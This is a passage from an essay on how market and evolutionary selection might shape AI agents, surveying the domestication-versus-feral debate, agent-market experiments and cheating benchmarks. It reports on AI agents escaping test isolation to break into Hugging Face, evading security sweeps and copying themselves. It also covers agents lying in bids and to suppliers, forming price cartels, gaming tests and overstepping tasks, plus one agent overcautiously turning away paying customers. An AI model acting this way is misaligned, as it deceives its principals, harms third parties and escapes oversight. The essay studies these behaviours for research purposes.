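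Boudry and Friederich call selection by people domestication and contrast it with blind selection, in which nobody chooses. A domesticated population goes feral when it escapes human control and reproduces on its own. By this standard AI is still domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop, release and retire. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then predicts that AI will be selfish based on the effects of blind selection.

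Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. An army could select AI systems for being lethal, and those systems would be as domesticated as a fighting dog.

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition between companies necessarily makes products more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators set standards and accidents are expensive. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and even its developers don't fully understand how it works. Another difference is that a plane crash kills the airline's own customers, while an AI agent could mostly harm people who never bought it.

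A selfish AI might hide its motives from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Their reply works against the claim that selection *creates* selfish AI, but a system that became selfish some other way could still pass the selectors' tests.

Even if people can breed AI to be obedient, they may also breed it to maximize. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that developers have selected chess programs for ability for decades without making them harder to control. Those programs are obedient, but they also look for the highest-rated move. A dairy farmer can likewise breed cows that are docile and give more and more milk. The domestication analogy is a good reply to the prediction that AI will be selfish, but it gives little reason to expect satisficers.

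*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* sides with Boudry and Friederich and expects selection for usefulness to make AI submissive and sycophantic. It warns that such AI may confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make their views more extreme. If so, the user's approval is a flawed proxy for the user's good, and a sycophantic agent may pursue that approval too hard.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

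In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Experiments with simple digital organisms suggest that the ecosystem scenario reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception. In one such experiment, Tierra, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time.

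This distinction closely matches Boudry and Friederich's, but Müller and colleagues think breeding is much less stable for AI than for animals. Farmers select cows for traits that don't help them escape, such as the taste of their milk, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape. People other than the developer can also do the selecting. A developer may select a model for docility, but a platform that uses it may then select for engagement, and a criminal may select for evading filters.

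Attempts to regain control of AIs could favor the ones that are best at evading it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the paper from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares such attempts to antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria unless they kill every one. Suppose a million unauthorized copies of an AI are running, and 1,000 of them are good at hiding. Each security sweep removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of those that are good at hiding. After three sweeps, about one ordinary copy and 125 of the others remain. If these copy themselves, nearly all of the next million will be good at hiding.

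Boudry answers that selection by many breeders is still breeding. Thousands of people produced the breeds of dog, and their different tastes made it less likely that all dogs would end up alike. AI companies retrain models that appear deceptive, so deception is a disadvantage. This assumes that the companies notice the deception, which successful deception would prevent.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, and the better versions produce further versions. Müller and colleagues see this system as a step toward an ecosystem, but Boudry sees it as breeding because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce.

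PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's criticism in July, with a response. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people can judge a complex AI only by its behavior, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution, but say it could allow a transition to an ecosystem.

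Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that animal breeders also judged animals by appearance and behavior for thousands of years, without knowing genetics. He criticizes the appeal to precaution because avoiding a technology has downsides too, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. He thinks someone will probably release them eventually, by accident or on purpose, and expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

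So the two sides agree on a policy but not on how breeding could turn into uncontrolled evolution. Boudry and Friederich think this would require AIs to copy themselves without human supervision, vary, and compete for resources such as computing time over many generations. Müller and colleagues describe a more gradual route, in which deception gives AI leverage over people and helps it gain the ability to replicate with heritable changes. Hendrycks thinks AIs don't need to escape, because competition will lead companies to hand over more and more decisions to them, until AIs develop the next AIs and people have little influence over the result.

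Rana and Singh (2026) object in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until it can be measured. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, not just the model, for how far it has become able to evolve.

An incident from the summer of 2026 shows why the line is hard to draw. OpenAI had placed about 1,200 agents in isolated environments for a cybersecurity test. According to *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), the agents found a system they could all reach and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A commenter on Boudry's essay argued that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. The agents had certainly escaped some human control, but they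 spread information rather than altered copies of successful agents, which is closer to imitation than to natural selection. Brennan and colleagues caution that the incident doesn't establish how the agents acquired their behavior.

In *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous* (2026), Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject the view, common in this debate, that selfishness is the main danger. The simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues show that selection can do damage without selfishness.

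### Two markets and a control

One of those markets fined agents for wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and the other charged them per token. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, with 20 agents and 25 rounds per run. Every agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and started with 1,000 units of money. When an agent went bankrupt, a copy of one of the five most profitable agents, rewritten by the same model, replaced it.

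The rewriting could have changed the agents even without selection, for instance if the model tended to add advice about working carefully. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore also ran ten trials of a neutral condition with no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents.

| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
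|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The changes in the neutral condition were not statistically significant, but they suggest that rewriting alone may have made the agents more careful. Some of the rise to 94 percent could have come from this drift, although accuracy ended significantly higher than in the neutral condition. The fall to 10 percent is stronger evidence of selection, because it was in the opposite direction to the drift.

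The surviving instructions show how the agents adapted. Agents inherited advice such as "Double-check your calculations" when mistakes were heavily penalized, while their instructions included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" when token use was heavily penalized.

Accuracy fell in the second market because this model makes more mistakes when it doesn't write out its working. Across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and tokens used was 0.82. Selection for short answers therefore also lowered accuracy, and a customer who paid less for long answers would have ended up with wrong ones, although nobody had offered a reward for being wrong.

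It also reduced variety. In eight of the ten runs with a charge per token, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral condition.

This experiment shows selection, because the population changed as copies of some agents replaced others. It does not directly measure maximizing. Token use is a rough measure of effort, but an agent can write a lot and still stop at the first acceptable answer. The agents in the second market weren't clearly satisficers either, because their instructions were to answer without working anything out, let alone checking whether the answer was good enough.

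The payment rules help explain when selection goes beyond "good enough". In the first market, an agent earned 100 units per answer and lost 500 for each mistake, so it broke even at 80 percent accuracy. An agent with 85 percent accuracy would have gained 25 units per round on average and probably survived. An agent with 94 percent accuracy would have gained 70, making it more likely to be among the five most profitable and have its instructions copied. Bankruptcy set a minimum standard, and copying the top earners kept pushing the population above it. If the researchers had copied any solvent agent, the population would have faced much less pressure to improve on 85 percent.

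Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market that charged for both mistakes and tokens, but their averages allow a rough estimate of what would happen in one. The accurate agents used 283 more tokens per answer than the terse ones and were right 84 percentage points more often. At one unit per token, the accurate agents would be charged less overall only if the fine for a mistake were more than about 337 units (283 / 0.84). With a lower fine, selection would still favor the terse agents.

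Pilgrim and colleagues present the experiment as showing that such evolution is possible, not as a realistic market. They used one model and one simple kind of task, and they adjusted the rewriting instructions, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. The agents didn't trade or communicate. The two markets differed in both the fine and the token charge, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of either.

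Real customers would probably notice a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten. But they often pay for tokens, and in some kinds of work nobody checks the answers, so an owner might select for agents that do too little, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

The underlying model can matter as well as the incentives. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, in which agents repeatedly decided whether to give to one another. The better-performing half survived each generation, and their advice went to the agents that replaced the rest. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell among those based on GPT-4o. The experiment had no neutral condition, so these changes may be partly due to how each model tended to write new strategies.

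### Agents that learn to win

Competition can also change an agent without replacing it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people said which they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

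The table gives results for the second version. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its original version minus 50 percent, in percentage points. The last two columns give the percentage of messages that misrepresented the product (in the sales task) or contained disinformation (in the other two tasks).

| Task and model | Gain | False or misleading before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
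| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also tested for populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behavior. Across both versions of the training, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more truthful. So competition for an audience doesn't have to reward falsehood, though it usually did in these simulations. Like the simulated customers, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 56 percent of 925 comparisons.

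Choosing the winning message is a form of selection, but it selects among messages during a model's training, not among agents competing to survive. The result supports Hendrycks's concern that competition can weaken good conduct. It doesn't support his claim that natural selection makes AI selfish, because the trained models may just have learned what their audiences like.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bid for contracts in 50 imaginary business scenarios. Each agent knew its own true abilities and costs. Another AI played the client and chose a winner based only on the bidders' statements, and a third AI compared those statements with the facts. After a bidding session, an agent could review what had happened and rewrite its own instructions.

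With permission to deceive, the model Qwen3-Max won 12 percent of its bids before revising its instructions and 56 percent afterward. Its statements also contained more falsehoods after the revision. GPT-5 won 46 percent after revision. The agents' real abilities had not changed, so they won by presenting themselves differently.

But the agents did not learn to deceive from competition. Before any revision, and without any mention of deception, each of the six models told at least one falsehood in 84 to 94 percent of single-bid sessions. Permission to deceive made falsehoods more common but changed no model's win rate by more than four percentage points. Ying and colleagues think revision helped the agents win because they learned to make their lies more coherent.

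Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that no rival strategy can spread once a population adopts it. Their experiment shows individual learning under competition, but it can't establish evolutionary stability because each agent revised its instructions only once per run and successful agents did not replace unsuccessful ones. The client also couldn't verify any claims, whereas a real client might check references or refuse to hire the same bidder again.

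Neither of these experiments measured maximizing. A satisficer's win rate might also rise if its owner raised its aspiration level. A test for maximizing would have to give the agent a level at which it could stop. For example, researchers could tell a sales agent that 50 sales are enough, then record whether it keeps making its pitch more aggressive after the fiftieth.

### When every copy faces the same risk

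Brennan and colleagues study selection with a growth model. An agent must choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards only one of these choices, and it is the same one for every copy of the agent. Each copy that made the rewarded choice produces a fixed number of new copies, and the others produce none.

Let *p* be the share of generations that reward the task, *f* the share of copies that choose it and *m* the number of new copies each successful one produces. The population's long-run growth rate is:

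*p* ln(*mf*) + (1 − *p*) ln[*m*(1 − *f*)]

This is highest when *f* = *p*. If the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations, the population grows fastest when 80 percent of its copies choose the task. Suppose each successful copy produces two new ones, and that over ten generations the environment rewards the task eight times and the rule twice:

| Share of copies choosing the task | One copy's chance of success | Copies after ten generations, per original copy |
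|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 74% | 4.4 |
| 80% | 68% | 6.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |

The agent that always chooses the task is the most likely to succeed in any one generation, but all its copies die the first time the environment rewards the rule instead. The risky project that multiplied a firm's capital by 2.5 or 0.2 failed for much the same reason.

The copies in the winning mixture divide themselves in exactly the proportion that maximizes long-run growth. They have no aspiration level, so the mixture isn't a form of satisficing. The model therefore shows how selection can eliminate agents that maximize their individual chance of success, but it doesn't show that selection favors agents that settle for less.

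The result depends heavily on all copies sharing the same risk. If each copy had its own separate 80 percent chance that the task would be rewarded, a large population that always chose the task would grow by about 60 percent per generation, compared with 36 percent for the mixture. Owners of real agents also don't usually lose every copy for good, since they can restart an agent from a saved file. The model fits best where one failure would lead people to abandon a design everywhere, perhaps after a serious accident or a change in the law.

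Brennan and colleagues also ask whether good conduct would last if the agent learned it from experience. In a test environment that rewards only completed tasks, selection favors an agent that always chooses the task. Giving the agent a second objective with a fixed weight doesn't solve the problem, because a valuable enough task will outweigh that objective. An agent can do better by learning how often people reward each choice in each situation, which Brennan and colleagues call socialization.

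Later training can undo this. Suppose people have rewarded an agent 900 times for obeying the rule and 100 times for completing the task, and it chooses the task in proportion, 10 percent of the time. If it then goes through rounds that reward only the task, it will choose the task 18 percent of the time after 100 rounds and half the time after 800, so violations become more common long before they are as common as obedience. With ten times as much earlier experience, the agent would take 8,000 rounds to choose the task half the time. An agent that forgets old experience changes faster.

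A company that wanted an agent to keep a learned limit on its effort would face the same difficulty if it later trained the agent only on results. It could instead make the limit a fixed prohibition, which no later training in this model would remove, but the agent would then keep to the limit even when that was a mistake.

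## What the buyers and developers of AI reward

A company that trains its agent only on results may unintentionally weaken the agent's restraint. Whether the company would want to restore it depends on what it gains from an agent that pursues results aggressively. Economists have long studied a similar question about employees, and have found that an employer can do badly by rewarding whatever is easiest to measure, and that an owner can sometimes earn more by hiring a manager who does not try to maximize profit.

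### Speed and care

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the work. A strong reward for the measured part draws effort away from the rest. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative thinking and anything else the tests leave out.

Suppose an agent has 10 hours for a piece of work. If it spends *s* hours on speed and *c* hours on care, the work is worth √(*sc*) to its principal:

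| Hours on speed | Hours on care | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the principal can measure only speed and pays a bonus for it, the agent spends all 10 hours on speed and the work is worthless. On a flat wage, the agent gains nothing by favoring speed, so it may as well divide its time the way the principal asks. The flat wage can be better even if the agent works less, since six hours divided evenly still produce work worth 3.

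Employers pay bonuses partly because people on a flat wage may put in less effort. *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that developers can, at least in principle, design AI agents that don't shirk, which would remove one reason for strong rewards. But developers still need some rewards, because they make agents useful partly by training them to score well on some measure.

They could stop rewarding speed beyond a certain level. If the agent needs five hours to reach that level and gains nothing by exceeding it, it has five hours left for care, and the principal gets the full value of 5. In this case the principal is better off with an agent that satisfices on the measured part of the job. But the threshold has to be about right. A target that took eight hours to reach would leave two for care and reduce the value to 4.

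Searching more extensively with a flawed proxy can also leave a principal worse off. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes a 2025 model by the economist Annie Liang in which "AI clones" look for matches on people's behalf. The clones can search an infinite population, but each represents its owner slightly inaccurately. When a good match depends on many traits, people do better by meeting two others in person than by relying on the clones' search.

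Buyers can see an agent's speed on the first day but may take months to discover its carelessness. They may therefore choose an agent that maximizes whatever they can measure, which a fully informed buyer would not want.

### Owners who don't want profit maximizers

Even an owner who can measure profit perfectly may not want a manager who maximizes it, because a manager with different aims can change how rivals behave. John Vickers (1985) showed this in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm*, as did Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*.

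In Schaffer's two-firm example, each firm earns $16 if both maximize profit, but a spiteful firm can earn $18 by producing more and making its rival cut back. An owner can achieve this by paying the manager as if every unit sold brought in an extra $3. If both owners use such contracts, each ends up adding $2.40 per unit, and each firm's profit falls to $11.52.

When firms compete by setting prices, an owner can gain from a manager who holds back. Imagine two food trucks that park side by side. Each sells this many lunches an hour, where both prices are in dollars:

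12 − own price + 0.8 × the other truck's price

Ignoring costs, if both trucks maximize profit, each charges $10, sells 10 lunches and earns $100 an hour. If one owner instead hands pricing to an agent that always charges $12, the other truck's most profitable price rises to $10.80, and the truck with the agent earns $103.68 an hour. A profit-maximizing agent would have reason to undercut the other truck, and the other owner would expect that, so both trucks would end up back at $10.

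The restrained agent therefore earns its owner more only if the rival knows about the restraint and believes it will last. A manager's contract can give the rival some assurance, but a company can replace software in minutes. AI agents might still be able to assure each other, since *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that they may be able to read one another's source code and act on what they find.

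### How other buyers' agents affect the choice

*An Economy of AI Agents* argues that what an agent is worth to one buyer depends on which agents other buyers have. The food trucks illustrate this. The table shows what one truck earns per hour with each kind of agent:

| | Other truck uses restrained agent | Other truck uses maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrained agent, always charges $12** | $115.20 | $103.68 |
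| **Maximizer** | $116.64 | $100.00 |

The owner should buy whichever design the other truck doesn't have, the maximizer or the restrained agent, so neither can take over the whole market. If there were many such pairs of trucks and owners copied whichever design earned more on average, the mixture would settle at about 72 percent restrained agents. If owners instead copied whichever truck in a pair earned more, maximizers would spread, because in a mixed pair the maximizer earns $116.64 and the restrained agent earns $103.68.

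This restraint makes lunch customers pay more. *An Economy of AI Agents* raises the possibility of backdoor collusion, in which a single seller could supply competing firms with agents that are good at keeping prices high together. Pricing algorithms have learned to collude on their own in simulations, and there is real-world evidence from German gas stations, which began using algorithmic pricing in 2017. Firms that want restrained agents are therefore not always seeking safety.

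In bargaining, a principal often gains by sending an agent who is less eager to reach a deal. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose a used machine is worth $100 to its seller and $200 to its buyer. Two ordinary agents might agree on $150. A seller's agent known to refuse anything below $170 could get $170, because the buyer would still gain $30. But if the buyer sends an agent that refuses to pay more than $130, there is no sale, and the two sides lose the $100 they could have shared. *An Economy of AI Agents* warns of a race to the bottom of this kind, since people can choose an AI's preferences much more freely than a human negotiator's.

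Those agents have a threshold for accepting an offer, as satisficers do. Unlike Simon's house seller, they don't lower it when good offers are scarce, which makes them profitable but also puts deals at risk.

*An Economy of AI Agents* cites a 2025 experiment by Zhu and colleagues that found large differences in the deals AI agents got for their users. Buyers therefore have reason to pay for agents that bargain better. But a better bargainer might be more skilled or might simply demand more, so these differences alone don't show that buyers want maximizers.

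All of this assumes that buyers can tell agents apart. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes another model, in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines, and some "mutant" machines multiply faster than they should. If buyers can't perfectly distinguish the mutants from machines that work properly, the mutants spread until the economy produces nothing for people. The model is deliberately extreme, but it illustrates how a market can select for something that no buyer would choose.

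### Agents that run a business

The company Andon Labs tests AI models by having them run businesses and scoring them only on profit. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate and set prices, and its score is its final bank balance. In a related test, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

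Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports how much the models earned and how they behaved:

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
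| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected price cartels, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or had clearly made the number up. By this standard, the most profitable model was also the most honest, so a model can do very well here without deceiving anyone.

Individual lies were profitable, however. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00 for a soda. The model was paying $1.35 and had asked for a discount to $1.00 but not received it. The new supplier matched the invented price. A company that looked only at the final balance would reward this lie.

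Opus 5.5 stopped joining cartels and earned about 17 percent less than Opus 5, but the refusal to join cartels can't explain the drop, because the earnings come from games in which each model ran its machine alone, with no rivals to collude with. The drop could be mostly chance, since the leaderboard gave Opus 5's average a margin of about $2,100 in either direction.

The most profitable agent also isn't always the best purchase. A simulated year with Astra cost $810 in fees, compared with $104 for GPT-6 Sol. If the profits were real, an owner with one machine would still make $381 more with Astra after fees. But an owner with seven machines could run all seven on Sol for less than it costs to run one on Astra. When AI fees are a large part of the budget, the buyer has reason to accept a slightly worse result.

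Profit also depends on more than general ability. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads some broad rankings of AI models, came 12th on Vending-Bench 2, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item. The model suspected that it was being tested and remembered details from the paper describing the test. It treated bankrupt suppliers as traps, ordered too little at a time to get wholesale prices and haggled weakly. Its caution hurt its score, but it might have been less cautious if it had believed its customers were real.

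Competition led the models to use more aggressive tactics. The Ukrainian report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes an arena game in which the models bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its 65-cent margin by one cent, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The models could report one another to a simulated management, but it never intervened. A real company might be investigated for agreeing on prices, but the game's final balance doesn't account for that risk.

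In a test with real money, the least active agent won. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes how Andon Labs gave three models $1,000 for each of five businesses, which the models had to invent and run themselves. All 15 businesses lost money:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
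| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule very strictly. Fable made almost all the sales but spent more on advertising than it earned. Individual results ranged from an $18 loss to a $503 loss on two sales of funeral programs.

An agent that did nothing would have beaten all of them. Astra's inactivity could mean that it was a maximizer that saw no profitable opportunity, a satisficer content with a small loss, or an agent too cautious to be useful. Three days is a very short time for a business to recover its advertising costs. An investor would probably not choose Astra based on this ranking, because a company with no sales has little prospect of growing.

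### Paying for less effort

Contest organizers want the highest score, but many paying customers want an adequate result at a low price. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to get the top score on one group of tests, and wrote almost four times as much text as a typical competitor. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that its price isn't justified for many tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considers it no better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but well worth using on long or difficult tasks.

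O'Shei recommends calling expensive models only when cheaper ones get stuck. Suppose a cheap model costs $3 per task and produces an acceptable result 85 percent of the time. A company that tries it first and uses the $26.54 model for the rest pays an average of $6.98 per task, about a quarter of the cost of always using the expensive model. The company is satisficing because it stops at the first acceptable result. To do this, it has to recognize failures, which is hard when nobody checks the work.

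Developers also sell models that let customers adjust how much effort the model makes. Anthropic included this option in Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. On a coding test, the medium setting matched the best score of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 76 percent fewer tokens. The highest setting beat Sonnet 4.5's score by 4.3 percentage points with 48 percent fewer tokens. Going from medium to highest effort therefore added 4.3 points but roughly doubled the number of tokens, and Anthropic let customers decide whether that was worthwhile.

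OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* (2025) gives developers sample instructions for agents with an aspiration level and for agents that persist. One instruction tells the model to stop searching once about 70 percent of its results point to the same place. Another tells it to keep going until it has completely solved the user's problem. OpenAI evidently expected some customers to want the first kind of agent and others the second.

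Like a penalty for long answers, a low-effort setting saves money without necessarily limiting how far an agent will go to complete a task.

Many users object to agents that do too much. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, mostly from programmers' websites and similar forums. An AI classifier labeled 43 percent as overeagerness, by far the largest specific category, and only 6 percent as reward hacking, where an agent games the measure of success instead of doing the job. About four-fifths of the complaints involved either no real damage or damage the user could undo.

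These are unverified reports, and the project looked for misbehavior, so it has no category for agents that stop too soon. Users may complain about lazy agents just as often, and they may keep buying an agent that annoys them if it saves them time. The complaints are good evidence that some customers would value restraint, but they don't show how much those customers would pay for it.

### Training agents to stay within bounds

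Developers have put considerable work into keeping agents within their tasks. This is contrary to Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that companies would not penalize an AI for doing too much or trying too hard, because such penalties would reduce profits.

When Anthropic announced its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it said they were 65 percent less likely than an earlier model to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks that invited them. Anthropic presumably expected customers to like this, since it included the claim in a product announcement. Opus 5.5 considered joining cartels about thirty times and refused each time, which also suggests that a model's conduct can improve a great deal between versions, though Andon Labs did not identify the cause.

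OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in September 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

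Delaying a flagship model in a competitive market is costly, so OpenAI's delay is strong evidence against the view that companies will always sell whatever works hardest. But the delay may still have served OpenAI's commercial interests. Customers might have abandoned a deceptive model, and the company already had legal and political reasons to be careful after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

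The prediction is better supported if it concerns effort alone. The tests and training described here mostly target how agents reach a goal, such as by cheating or exceeding their authority. An agent could learn to respect all these limits and still look for the highest-scoring option within them. GPT-6 Astra, for example, made a record profit without lying. There is much less evidence that companies train agents to stop at a good result when they could get a better one legitimately, apart from settings that save computing costs.

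*Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that some models almost never cheated on standard tasks but cheated more on harder versions. It suggests that training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. In 72 percent of the cases of cheating, the model explicitly justified the exploit in its written reasoning, often as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

In the same study, simple changes to the environment that made cheating harder also reduced it by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 percent, which implies a drop from about 6.5 percent of attempts to 0.8 percent. The agents completed just as many tasks. A company can therefore sometimes get more restraint without losing any results.

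### Cheating rates and customers

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing test results for many models side by side. One part of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives results for a range of models:

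| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. For Opus 5.5 the range is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its place among the leaders is uncertain. But chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and also sells private tests to AI developers.

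Differences this large suggest that developers can do a lot about cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute came to a similar conclusion. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability tests. According to CyberScoop, the institute's researchers found no link between a model's ability and its tendency to cheat, and attributed the cheating to training methods.

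The tracker doesn't measure sales, so its data can't establish which kind of agent gains customers. Buyers also could not have used its results before it existed. The seven lowest rates are all for OpenAI and Anthropic models, but even if those models had the highest sales, restraint might not be the reason, because models also differ in price, speed and ability. A better test would compare how customers responded to the published rates of otherwise similar models.

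A high cheating rate isn't a reliable sign of a maximizer. An agent that tampers with a test instead of fixing the program may be maximizing its score, or it may be a satisficer that took the first plan that would pass, which happened to be less work than the honest one. To distinguish the two, researchers could give the agent a task with an easy honest solution that passes and a cheat that scores higher. A satisficer that found the honest solution first would stop there, but a score maximizer would still cheat.

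*Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. It scores each agent separately for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Both were present in 25 cases. The combination is especially bad for customers, because deception hides overreach that would otherwise be a reason to switch to another product.

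### Who pays for the damage

Even if customers care little about harm to other people, courts can give companies a financial reason to prevent it. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. If it wins, developers will have to weigh the cost of such damage against the gains from persistent agents.

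Suppose removing an agent's limits would earn a company an extra $2 million a year but carry a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage to others. The expected damage is $10 million a year, so a company that had to pay for all of it would keep the limits. But a company worth $100 million can't lose more than that, however large the damage. Its expected loss is only $1 million a year, so removing the limits is profitable. A much larger company would also remove them if it expected courts to hold it responsible in only one case out of ten. Liability is therefore likely to restrain large developers more than small firms that use their models.

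Whether an action was foreseeable may matter a great deal in such cases. *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that few legal systems hold anyone responsible for actions they could not foresee or control. The law on human agents also limits a principal's responsibility to actions within the agent's authority. It is unclear how that limit would apply to an AI whose owner told it only to make a million dollars, and the paper predicts that AI agents will need new rules.

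Published tests could make it harder for a company to claim that it couldn't have predicted an agent would cheat at work, especially if the agent cheated in half of its test runs. This gives buyers a reason to check cheating rates even if cheating doesn't bother them. It could also discourage developers from running or publishing such tests, unless regulators require them.

### Giving an AI what it wants

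Training may leave an AI with preferences its developers never intended, such as a desire for high scores from whatever grades its work. Some AI safety researchers propose satisfying such preferences when doing so takes few resources, because an AI that already had most of what it wanted would have little reason to cheat for more. The developer would guarantee the AI a high score as long as nobody caught it undermining human control, and add a small bonus for good work.

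This proposal would work only on an AI with something like an aspiration level, a point at which it stops seeking more. It might backfire if the AI had both an ambitious goal and one that takes few resources to satisfy, because once the smaller goal was satisfied, the ambitious one could determine the AI's behavior.

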